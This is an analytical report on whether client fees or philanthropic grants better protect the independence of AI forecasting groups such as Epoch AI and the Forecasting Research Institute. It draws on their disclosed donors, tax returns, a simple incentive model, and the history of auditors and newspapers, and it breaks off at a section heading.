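# Whether earned revenue makes AI forecasting groups more or less independent than philanthropy

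## What does independence mean for a group that forecasts AI?

Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) are research groups that publish data and forecasts on how fast the computing power of artificial intelligence is growing, what AI systems can do, and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Governments, investors and AI companies rely on this work, and some of them pay for it. Foundations and private donors pay for much of the rest. Either kind of funder could in principle bias what a group publishes, and people in the field disagree about which is the greater worry.

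Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models. They founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Epoch now keeps databases of models, chips and data centers, builds and runs benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), and projects trends. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months.

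FRI mostly produces forecasts by recruiting panels of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, and collecting their probabilities. It builds on the research of Philip Tetlock, its chief scientist. Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* also lists work on how to reward truthful answers about the distant future. Its main AI project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey.

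### The kinds of money

Earned revenue is money a group receives for a service, such as a commissioned report, a model evaluation, a consultation or a subscription. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists consultations for an arm of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Research is commissioned when a client orders and pays for it, whether or not anyone publishes the result. One example is Epoch's study for the investment firm Sequoia Capital Global Equities on scaling trends in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward.

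It matters whether the client is the user of the work or its subject. In user-paid work, the client, such as an investor or a ministry, will act on the answer and loses if it is wrong. In subject-paid work, the client is the party being assessed, as when an AI company pays for an evaluation of its own model.

Philanthropic funding means grants and donations for which the giver gets no service in return. Core funding is a grant that the group may spend as it chooses. In October 2026, Epoch received $22.7 million in core funding from Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A project grant funds a specific piece of work, such as the public tracker of data centers for which the same foundation gave Epoch $2.74 million in March 2026.

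The label on a payment is only a rough guide to what the payer expects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the notice of a $10.08 million award to FRI in February 2025, labels the award "general support" but also names purposes, including research on forecasting existential risk and on early warning signals. Grants and fees can also be hard to tell apart. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, is among Epoch's donors for work on tracking biological AI models, but Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes an analysis of such models for Sentinel Bio as a paid service, with a private report for the client.

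### Four freedoms

Most policies on independence begin with editorial independence, the right to decide what a publication says without the payer's approval. A payer can fully respect that right and still influence which questions a group takes up, what the public sees, and whether the group survives. It therefore helps to separate four freedoms: to reach any conclusion, to choose the questions, to publish and disclose who paid, and to keep operating if a funder leaves.

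People usually take independence to mean the freedom to reach any conclusion. It can be hard to tell whether a group has lost that freedom. For example, the wiki page *Forecasting Research Institute* quotes a report on an exercise in which superforecasters estimated, for a client, where Covid-19 came from. Partway through, the client questioned them about their assessments and asked for their reactions to several studies and articles. Over the next few days, their confidence in a natural origin fell from 73% to 67%, then began to climb back. They may have lowered it because the client pointed to evidence they had missed or because they wanted to be polite to the person paying, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

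A funder can narrow the questions a group studies without influencing its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) received $100,000 to work with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's lab on a test of how well language models forecast. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*, the money came through the foundation's call for projects that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Nothing suggests that FRI was reluctant to do the work, but the foundation had picked the topic before FRI applied. Formal rules seldom cover this kind of influence. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rules out funding that would forbid an area of inquiry, but that rule would still allow a funder to pay for some areas and not others.

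Epoch AI has sometimes compromised on publication by giving the client a short private report on its own strategic questions and releasing the data to the public. It did this for Sentinel Bio and for ARIA, a British government research agency. The compromise works when the data are the valuable part, but less well when the findings themselves must stay secret. In 2025, Epoch was hesitant to evaluate unreleased models because non-disclosure agreements might stop it from sharing what it learned. Disclosing who paid is also separate from publishing the results, as Epoch found when it told only those contributors who asked that OpenAI was funding its FrontierMath benchmark. Transluce goes further than most groups and publishes percentages. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

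Whether a group could survive a funder's departure depends above all on its largest-funder share, the fraction of its income that comes from its biggest funder. Losing a funder that provides 80% of its income would close the group or leave only a small part of it, while losing one that provides 10% would mean a year of tighter budgets. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and many co-authors, including Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla, propose that audit firms avoid material dependence on any one client. They note that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, and suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier companies to serve.

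Funders also leave for reasons unrelated to a group's findings. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of Coefficient Giving's money to two stock market listings. METR, an evaluator funded by donations, also receives model access and usage credits from the AI companies it has worked with, which those companies could also withdraw.

### Why forecasts are more exposed than most research

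If a weather forecaster shades a forecast to please someone, the error shows by the next afternoon. Some AI forecasts can also be checked fairly soon, such as projections of chip shipments, which can be compared with data within a few quarters. The AI forecasts that attract the most attention can't be checked that quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chance of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The models' median estimate was 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. FRI's human experts, who had answered a similar question a few months earlier, estimated 2%.

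Waiting until 2050 would do little to settle which forecast was better. If no catastrophe happens, the 2% forecast will have given that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the 6% forecast 0.94, so the evidence will favour the lower number by a factor of only 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04. A forecaster could have tripled the estimate to suit a funder, or cut it to a third, and that outcome would not reveal it.

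When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced its launch, it listed "reciprocal scoring" among the ideas it would explore for questions that never resolve or resolve too late. The method rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard, but offers little protection if everyone on the panel leans the same way.

Because the forecast cannot be checked against the outcome, much depends on the researchers' choices, including whom they survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports FRI's expert survey, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A different but equally qualified panel could therefore produce a noticeably different median.

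Forecasting groups also choose how to word their questions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal examined a question about how fast AI would progress. The question in effect asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict, but FRI's report had treated the answers as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios themselves. FRI corrected the report's wording and maintained that the main findings stood. Nobody has suggested that money played a part, but the episode shows that a phrase can greatly change what a headline number means, even in a survey run by specialists in such questions.

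The choice of trend can matter most of all. Here is an invented example. Suppose an analyst thinks that AI will be able to do some economically important job once the largest training runs use 1,000 times as much compute as they do at the start of 2027. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

log(1,000) / log(*g*).

Compute has grown fourfold a year on average over the past six years, but it has only doubled each year in the past two because electricity is scarce. With *g* = 4, the wait is 5.0 years and AI takes over the job at the end of 2031. With *g* = 2, the wait is 10.0 years and the date is the end of 2036. A competent analyst could defend either rate to hostile colleagues, the first because it rests on more data and the second because it reflects the current electricity shortage. The threshold of 1,000 is also a guess, and raising it to 10,000 moves the two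 dates to 2033 and 2040.

Neither analyst has falsified anything, and both could publish all their data and code. Another year of data would help to tell the two rates apart, but the ministry or the fund wants its answer now. If the trend then breaks, the analyst can truthfully say that trends sometimes break. Forecasters face the same choice with real trends. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher on Epoch's index of capabilities than the trend in reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. Anyone extrapolating from that result has to decide whether the old trend or the recent jump is the better guide. An analyst who vaguely senses which answer the payer would like can choose that answer without noticing.

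### Actual and perceived bias

A result has actual bias if it differs from what the group would have published had somebody else paid, or nobody. It has perceived bias if a reasonable outsider who learns of the funding trusts it less, whether or not the money changed it. Older institutions address both. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate conflicts "real or perceived", and the code of ethics of the accountants' body ICAEW (2026) has members apply a "reasonable and informed third party test".

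In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) treats independence almost entirely as a matter of perception, meaning whether a reasonable observer would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. The essay maps the funding and careers that connect AI companies, effective altruist charities and the groups that offer to evaluate AI. FRI appears in the essay because one of its co-founders, Page Hedley, has also worked for OpenAI and the charity Longview Philanthropy. The essay does not identify any finding that money altered, but its argument does not depend on one, because on this view the groups lose credibility if enough readers find these connections suspicious.

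The perception standard alone, though, would count a group with a secret client as independent until the secret came out. Actual and perceived bias need separate tests, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Disclosing an awkward payment makes actual bias easier to catch but may well make the group look worse. Epoch discloses that it invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It also publishes projections of how much computing the world will buy. A reader may reasonably be uneasy about that combination without thinking that any particular projection is wrong.

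Perceived bias probably matters more for forecasters than for most researchers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 by rerunning an experiment, as a sceptic could with a laboratory result, so readers have to judge the forecast partly by who made it.

### The two arguments

Both sides of the dispute over funding start from the same fear, that a group will trim its findings to protect the next payment.

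Those who favour earned revenue argue that having many clients makes a group less dependent on any one of them. A group with forty clients, none providing more than a twentieth of its income, can publish a forecast that infuriates any one of them and carry on. A chipmaker, an electricity company, a ministry and a hedge fund also want different things, so they are unlikely to all push the group towards the same conclusion. A group that lives on one foundation must satisfy a funder with its own views about AI, and may not survive if that funder changes its mind. Clients who act on a forecast also lose money or make bad policy when it is wrong, which gives them a reason to pay for accuracy. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural payers for audits. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) holds that evaluators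 should be fairly compensated for their work, as in established industries.

Those who favour philanthropy reply that clients come back if they like what they got, so they can influence a group without stating any conditions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe future work depends on the result even when the fee does not. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes small assessors as especially vulnerable to dependence on the companies they assess. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has so far taken no payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. Having forty clients gives little protection if most of them have bet on AI and would like to hear that it will grow quickly. On this view, a foundation is not buying a report and has no product under assessment, and it pays a three-year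 core grant whatever the group forecasts next.

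## Who pays Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute today?

Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) both get most of their money from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Its listed grants to the two groups since 2022 total about $66 million. Epoch also names thirteen clients but doesn't publish what they pay. FRI reported no earned revenue in 2023 or 2024. Neither looks like the kind of group described in the argument for earned revenue, which has dozens of clients and could lose any one of them without much harm.

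### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, with amounts for all but one. The table totals these amounts by year, in US dollars.

| Donor | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to October) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,960,000 | 7,111,123 | 4,132,488 | 8,570,000 | 26,072,096 | 47,845,707 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | – | – | – | 646,000 | 646,000 |
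| Jaan Tallinn | – | – | – | 600,000 | – | 600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | – | – | – | 400,000 | – | 400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | – | – | – | 200,000 | – | 200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | – | – | 80,000 | 85,000 | – | 165,000 |
| Carl Shulman | – | 100,000 | – | – | – | 100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | – | – | – | 100,000 | – | 100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | – | not stated | – | not stated |
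| All stated amounts | 1,960,000 | 7,211,123 | 4,212,488 | 9,955,000 | 26,718,096 | 50,056,707 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 100% | 99% | 98% | 86% | 98% | 96% |

Overall, Coefficient Giving gave $47,845,707 of the $50,056,707 total, or 95.6%. The seven other donors with stated amounts gave $2.2 million between them, less than a tenth of the foundation's October 2026 grant.

Epoch came closest to a mixed donor base in 2025, when five donors other than Coefficient Giving gave $1.4 million. In January 2026, Epoch said it was trying to raise $3 million and could make good use of another $10 million (Epoch AI, 2026). By October, the only listed gifts from other donors were two from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, worth $646,000. Coefficient Giving had given $26.1 million in the same months.

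Epoch's list gives no duration for the October grant of $22.7 million. At the 2025 spending rate of about $5 million a year, the grant would last four and a half years, but Epoch's spending rose by 70% that year. If the grant covers three years, it provides $7.6 million a year. Epoch would then have to raise another $7.6 million a year elsewhere to bring Coefficient Giving's share of its income down to half. That is about 50% more than Epoch spent in 2025.

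All but $3.4 million of what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch is core funding, which comes with few restrictions. The rest paid for the data center tracker ($2.74 million), computing ($600,000) and improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark ($70,000). Although the foundation has funded few specific projects, its decisions largely determine how big Epoch can be.

Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's work. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that estimates of when advanced AI will arrive are central to the foundation's AI strategy, and that these estimates often draw on numbers from Epoch's reports. Like an investor or a ministry, the foundation has its own reason to want accurate numbers, but it gets mostly the same public reports as everyone else.

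### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI sells one-hour calls with a senior analyst, monthly briefings, longer studies and custom benchmarks. Its page for prospective partners lists no prices, but its director wrote in 2025 that Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and spends the profit mainly on public work.

Epoch AI lists thirteen clients since 2024 and seventeen pieces of work for them. It says the list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of those from the clients, because Epoch's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* forbid clients to mention Epoch publicly without its consent.

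Five of the thirteen clients are AI companies, and they account for nine of the seventeen pieces of work:

- OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In 2026 it also paid for an audit of the benchmark's data and for a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a related benchmark of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check.
- Google DeepMind commissioned an evaluation of the mathematical abilities of its Gemini Deep Think model, another of its "AI co-mathematician", and joint research.
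- xAI commissioned an evaluation of the mathematical abilities of Grok 4.
- Anthropic commissioned a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024.
- Blitzy, a smaller company, commissioned evaluations in software engineering.

Three clients are public bodies. Epoch has advised the European Union's AI Office and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it analysed trends in AI chips for ARIA. Two other clients, Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, are investors. AIA Labs bought consultations in 2025 and 2026.

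The other three work on energy or research. EPRI, a nonprofit that studies electricity, commissioned a report on how much power AI training will need. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, commissioned work on the cost of developing AI. METR, which is funded by donations, is paying for a benchmark of long software projects, so at least one of Epoch's fees comes indirectly from philanthropy.

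The evaluations of Grok 4 and Gemini Deep Think are subject-paid work. Google DeepMind also commissioned Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report on whether the growth of AI could continue to the end of the decade. It examined the supply of computing power, electricity and data, and found that each bottleneck could probably be overcome. The report isn't about Google DeepMind's products, but an AI developer has a stake in that finding, so this work is subject-paid too. The work for investors and governments is user-paid.

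Fees and gifts sometimes pay for the same product. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and Coefficient Giving later gave money to improve it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, funded the pilot of the open-problems benchmark for which OpenAI later bought a verifier. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of a model's ability, grew partly out of a method that Epoch developed in a paper Google DeepMind commissioned. Readers may therefore need to check more than one line of the list to find out who paid for a given number.

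### How much do the clients pay?

Epoch doesn't publish its fees, but some of its other figures give a rough idea. According to Epoch AI, it raised $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" in 2025, spent $5 million, and carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Its listed gifts for that year add up to $9,955,000. The difference is

$10,300,000 − $9,955,000 = $345,000.

If the entire remainder came from clients, earned revenue would be 3.3% of the money Epoch raised. But the remainder also includes the gift from Schmidt Sciences and every donation below $70,000, so the actual share would be lower.

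$345,000 looks too low for 13 projects, since it averages about $26,500 each. The projects included *AI in 2030* and a new tier of FrontierMath, with 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians. Epoch would have struggled to do either for $26,500, even without charging a consultant's rates.

Accounting could explain the mismatch. Epoch may count a grant in the year the money arrives rather than the year the foundation awards it. If only half of the $8.5 million grant of April 2025 counted towards that year's total, another $4.25 million must have come from other sources, such as clients or instalments of older grants. The timing of client fees is also uncertain, since several projects ran across 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have paid for most of the work before 2025.

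The same subtraction for 2024 gives a very different result, with about $3.1 million unexplained. Epoch reported that the 2025 total was 40% higher than the year before, which puts 2024 at about $7.4 million, but listed gifts for 2024 come to only $4.2 million. OpenAI's payments for FrontierMath may account for a good part of the gap, as Epoch built most of the original benchmark that year. But part of a $6.9 million grant that Coefficient Giving made in April 2023 may also have arrived in 2024.

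US charities report gifts and fees on separate lines of their tax returns, but Epoch's return for 2024 shows little about its overall mix of the two. The return covers only the new legal entity that Epoch was setting up, which took in $180,010. Most of the money still passed through Epoch's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a project's money and handles its accounts. Epoch operated under a sponsor until early 2025, and *Epoch impact report 2022* names Rethink Priorities as the sponsor at the time of that report.

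Even so, the return contains the only client fee that can be worked out from public records. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a copy of the return on a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data, shows $100,000 in fees and $80,010 in contributions. On one schedule, a charity of this size must add up the amount each customer paid above $5,000. Epoch entered $95,000, which is possible only if a single client paid the whole $100,000.

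The contributions are within $10 of the $80,000 that Sentinel Bio gave in September 2024. Epoch therefore probably recorded that payment as a gift, although its director has called the work a paid service.

If the 13 projects in 2025 had brought in $100,000 each, earned revenue would have been $1.3 million, about an eighth of the total. A single fee is a poor basis for an average, and a one-hour call costs far less than a benchmark. Still, a range of $0.3 million to $1.5 million seems reasonable for 2025, and earned revenue was quite possibly higher in 2024. Epoch's 2025 return, the first to cover a full year of its work as an independent charity, should show the actual figure.

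Counting these fees lowers the largest funder's share. The 96% above is Coefficient Giving's share of listed gifts, which leaves out client fees and small donations. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's listed grants were 83% of everything Epoch raised, including client fees.

The figure for 2026 will almost certainly be higher. Even if clients paid $2 million this year, probably more than in 2025, Coefficient Giving would account for about 91% of the total.

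### Epoch AI's shares in AI companies

Epoch AI's third source of money is the return on its investments, which include semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch explains that gains on these stocks would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. It reasons that the stocks are a hedge, since they will probably rise if AI advances quickly, which is when the public most needs good data.

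However, a report that AI spending is about to stall could lower the value of Epoch's reserves. How much this matters depends on the size of Epoch's shareholding and which shares it includes, and Epoch publishes neither. The reserves have probably grown a lot, since Epoch raised about $5 million more than it spent in 2025 and received a far larger sum in 2026.

Some of Epoch AI's clients know things that would move share prices. Epoch's terms forbid clients to give it such information, and state that Epoch and its staff may rely on that ban when they make investment decisions. The clause protects them against accusations of insider trading. It also confirms that staff may trade on their own account, and the terms don't require them to disclose what they own.

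### The Forecasting Research Institute's income

FRI had no programme service revenue (fees a charity earns for its work) in 2023 or 2024, according to the copy of its 2024 return on Siviq. Its income in 2024 was $3.1 million, of which 97% was contributions and nearly all the rest was investment income. It received no government grants that year.

Contributions to FRI came to $5,352,800 in 2022, $225,000 in 2023 and $3,014,850 in 2024. The drop in 2023 is less worrying than it looks because FRI uses accrual accounting. This method generally counts a grant when the donor promises it, so a three-year grant can appear entirely in the first year.

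Coefficient Giving's listed grants to FRI, nearly all made under its old name, add up to $17.8 million:

- $6,305,675 over three years, awarded in December 2022, for a forecasting platform and tests of forecasting methods, according to Open Philanthropy;
- $10,080,000 over three years, awarded in February 2025, as general support;
- $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts, according to Open Philanthropy;
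- $100,000 for the Open Philanthropy project to test how well language models forecast;
- $150,000 for a project with forecasters who disagree about AI, $75,000 as a prize for the write-up of a 2022 forecasting tournament, and $60,000 for an analysis of past forecasts, all listed by Open Philanthropy.

The foundation had also paid for planning work by Philip Tetlock in 2021, before FRI existed.

Public copies of FRI's tax return leave out donors' names, but the amounts suggest who some of them are. FRI's 2023 contributions exactly equaled the $75,000 prize plus the $150,000 project grant. Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* attributes a $2,676,400 grant to Good Ventures, a foundation that lists grants recommended by Open Philanthropy as its own. FRI's 2022 contributions were exactly twice that amount. At the end of 2024, donors still owed FRI $535,500 in promised grants, exactly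 half of the two-year grant for the expert panel, so FRI probably counted the full $1,071,000 as income that year.

If these matches are right, Coefficient Giving provided at least $6.6 million of the $8.6 million in contributions that FRI recorded over the three years, or 77%. The true share may well be higher, because the 2022 award was about $950,000 larger than the sum FRI recorded that year, and the rest may have come in 2024.

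The return also shows the total that large private donors gave above a threshold of 2% of total support, which was about $174,000 per donor. This provides a check that doesn't depend on matching amounts. The excess was $5.9 million, so those donors together gave at least $6.1 million, or 71% of all contributions. The return doesn't show how many such donors there were.

FRI's dependence on the foundation has probably increased since then. The February 2025 award is worth $3.4 million a year, nearly one and a half times what FRI spent in 2024. The foundation's forecasting programme, which has since closed, made that award, while its programme on risks from advanced AI funded the expert panel.

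At the end of 2024, FRI had $2.4 million in reserves that it could spend as it chose, about as much as it spent that year. Donors had restricted the use of another $2.7 million, whereas none of its reserves were restricted a year earlier. FRI also held $3.3 million in publicly traded securities, but its tax return doesn't identify them, so it's unclear whether FRI has a financial interest in AI shares, as Epoch does.

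FRI does work with the kinds of organisation that pay Epoch. Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2026 that FRI can influence AI governance by working directly with government agencies and frontier AI companies. He described advising them on high-stakes decisions about regulation and safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and reported some early results. Because much of this work is confidential, FRI has shared the details mainly with its funders, rather than publishing them, and asked the funders to judge how valuable the work was.

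Going by its tax return, FRI received no fees from these partners in 2023 or 2024. The latest return on Siviq covers 2024, so it is unclear whether any have paid since. An AI company could also have donated, because the return doesn't name contributors. If the partners pay nothing, FRI has no fee to lose by giving them bad news. It would still have reason to keep them happy, because use of its forecasts by a government agency or a leading AI company is good evidence of impact to show a foundation.

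### The two groups compared

| | Epoch AI | FRI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest annual income | $10.3 million raised in 2025 | $3.1 million in 2024 |
| Spending in the same year | $5 million | $2.3 million |
| Earned revenue | Unpublished; perhaps $0.3–1.5 million in 2025 | None in 2023 or 2024 |
| Listed grants from Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million since 2022 | $17.8 million since 2022 |
| Largest-funder share | 96% of listed gifts; about 83% of all money raised in 2025 | Probably at least 77% of contributions in 2022–2024 |
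| Named paying clients | Thirteen | None |
| Investments | Include AI and semiconductor shares | $3.3 million in traded securities at the end of 2024 |
| Still undisclosed | Fees from each client; length of the October 2026 grant; size of the Schmidt Sciences gift; value of the AI shares | Donors' names in the tax return; income since 2024; whether agencies or AI companies pay; which securities it holds |

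## Does having many paying clients dilute any one funder's influence?

Whether a group such as Epoch AI should look for more clients depends partly on whether having more of them would make it more independent. Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, supports the idea that it would. The theory holds that an organisation tends to comply with whoever controls the resources it needs. The pressure to comply grows with the importance of the resource and how freely the supplier can withhold it, and shrinks if the organisation can get the same resource elsewhere, such as from a second client.

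The theory doesn't settle how many clients a group needs, or whether several payers together constrain it less than one would. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, who reviewed decades of research on nonprofits' income, call the choice between many masters and one "an open question" in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*

Linda DeAngelo made a sharper version of this argument about auditors in 1981. A company hires and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. DeAngelo argued that a firm with many clients can resist this pressure better, because it could lose income from the others if outsiders discover that it bent its report for one. Reynolds and Francis note in *Does Size Matter?* (2000) that researchers have used this reasoning to treat the largest audit firms as more independent than small ones.

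### How many clients are enough?

A simple model shows what the argument requires. Suppose a group has *n* clients who all pay the same amount. One of them wants a more favourable result and will leave without it. By bending the result, the group keeps 1/*n* of its income. But with probability *p* somebody discovers what happened, and a share *q* of the other clients then leaves. Those clients provide (*n* − 1)/*n* of the income, so the expected loss from bending is

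*p* × *q* × (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Honesty pays when that loss is greater than 1/*n*, or, after multiplying both sides by *n*, when

*p* × *q* × (*n* − 1) > 1.

If half of the other clients leave after a discovery, *q* = 0.5. With two clients, the chance of discovery, *p*, would have to exceed 2 for the group to earn more by staying honest. That is impossible, so the group always earns more by bending. With 11 clients, honesty earns more if *p* is above 0.2, and with 21 clients, if it is above 0.1. The first ten extra clients therefore strengthen the financial incentive to stay honest far more than the next ten.

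The model covers only financial temptation. Most researchers also care about being right, and a disappointed client may complain but stay. If the client would leave only half the time, the chance of discovery needed to offset the temptation is also halved.

### Where the protection fails

Real clients rarely pay equal amounts, so a group could have forty clients and still be unable to afford a dispute with the largest. If one client provides a share *s* of a group's income, honesty towards that client pays when *p* × *q* × (1 − *s*) > *s*. With *q* still at 0.5, the chance of discovery must exceed 0.22 for a client worth 10% of income and 0.86 for one worth 30%. At 15%, the limit suggested in an Australian auditing standard that Reynolds and Francis cite, it must exceed 0.35. Once a client provides a third of the income, honesty doesn't pay even if discovery is certain.

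Clients who want the same answer have the influence of one large client. Suppose that five of a group's 21 equal clients have bet heavily on AI, and a gloomy forecast would drive away all five. Changing the forecast to please them saves 5/21 of the group's income, and leaves only 16 other clients who could punish it. An honest forecast earns more only if *p* × 0.5 × 16 > 5, so the chance of discovery, *p*, must exceed 0.63, compared with 0.1 if only one client would leave. The group is about as well protected as one with four equal clients whose interests are unrelated. If 15 of the 21 had made the same bet, it would have no protection.

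Secrecy weakens the argument further. If only the client sees a report, the chance that an outsider catches a biased one may be 1% or less, and at 1% a group would need more than 201 equal clients for honesty to be more profitable than bias. An investor who will trade on private advice has good reason to want it accurate, but a manager who ordered the report to persuade a board may not. Publishing forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an analyst who picks whichever of two defensible trends suits the client better leaves little evidence of bias.

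A client that matters little to an organisation as a whole can also be vital to the staff who serve it. Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from the client's sales because they lacked data on fees. By this measure, each Big Five audit firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the firm's total. But local offices signed the contracts and wrote the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of an office's total. Some offices had only one publicly listed client. Losing a large client could mean redundancies and lower pay for the partners in that office, whatever happened to the rest of the firm.

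Reynolds and Francis found no sign that audit offices went easy on their biggest clients in a study of 2,439 American companies that had made losses or were running short of cash in 1996. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive another year is supposed to say so publicly. Auditors were more likely to issue this warning when the client was large relative to the office, after allowing for the company's financial health. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a second study with the same result.

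Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the lawsuits and lost reputation that an auditor risks by badly auditing a prominent company. In the model, a larger client raises the fee at stake but can also raise *p* and *q*. The finding is evidence against the view that dependence on a fee must corrupt. But Francis, who sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission during a debate over new rules for auditors, held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms.

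The risk to an auditor's reputation doesn't always prevent bad audits. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that Enron later had to restate. Andersen managed the audit from its Houston office. Andersen's other clients left within months, as DeAngelo's argument predicts, but the prospect of losing them had not prevented the audit failure. Forecasters face less risk, since nobody is likely to sue them over an estimate for 2050.

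### What newspapers gained from advertisers

American newspapers offer the best historical support for replacing one patron with many customers. In 1870 most city dailies openly belonged to a political party. Parties gave them government printing contracts and jobs in return for loyal coverage. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) followed the dailies of 152 large cities over the next fifty years. The share that called themselves independent rose from 11% to 62%, or to 40% excluding those that called themselves independent-Republican or independent-Democratic. Meanwhile, advertising grew from half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64% in 1910.

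Newspapers also used the word "slander" less over time. In the 1850s it appeared about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January"; by the 1920s it appeared a thirtieth as often. Gentzkow and colleagues also compared coverage of two scandals involving Republican governments, one in the 1870s and one in the 1920s. Republican papers still left out damaging stories in the 1920s, but by then most city readers could find them in an independent paper.

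While advertising changed, paper and printing also became much cheaper, cities grew, and more newspapers competed for readers. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the rise in independent papers' share of circulation, but they can't separate the effect of advertising from the rest.

*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2009) isolated the role of advertising more directly, using data on 7,319 newspapers from 1880 to 1885. Petrova compared newspapers' stated affiliations with circulation-adjusted local advertising rates, controlling for fixed differences between counties and for changes in population, income and voting. Where rates were one standard deviation higher, a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent. She calculated that rising rates account for 32% of the growth in independent newspapers over those years.

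Advertising rates and independence might still have risen together for some other reason, such as a change in readers' tastes. To address this, Petrova used local rules in Massachusetts. Some towns restricted outdoor advertising, which made newspaper space more valuable, and some restricted the distribution of newspapers and handbills, which made it less valuable. These rules probably had little to do with party politics, because they followed a scandal over a medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. Differences in rates caused by the rules also predicted independence, though the estimated effect of 44 to 73 percentage points is too large to take literally. The final version, Petrova (2011), reaches the same conclusion.

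Her measure of independence suits the question about forecasters because it is based on whether editors could print what they liked. Independent papers could still be as biased as party papers. During the period, 280 papers went from partisan to independent and 259 went the other way. Most of the latter had low circulation and money trouble. A single rich patron could also outbid advertisers. Independent papers were scarcer in county capitals, where advertising rates were higher but parties had the most printing contracts to give out. Brooklyn's law allowed up to $100,000 a year for four official party papers, about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars.

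The history also supports a narrower claim than the one about many clients: advertising favored independence because advertisers paid to reach readers, and readers wanted the news. In the model that Gentzkow and colleagues use, a newspaper weighs a political payoff against the readers it would gain by printing an unwelcome story. The model doesn't include the number of advertisers. A company that commissions a study from Epoch AI is buying the study itself, so there is no comparable check on its influence over the content. The nearest equivalent in forecasting would be a client who pays for a dataset because the wider public already trusts it.

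### What advertisers gained from newspapers

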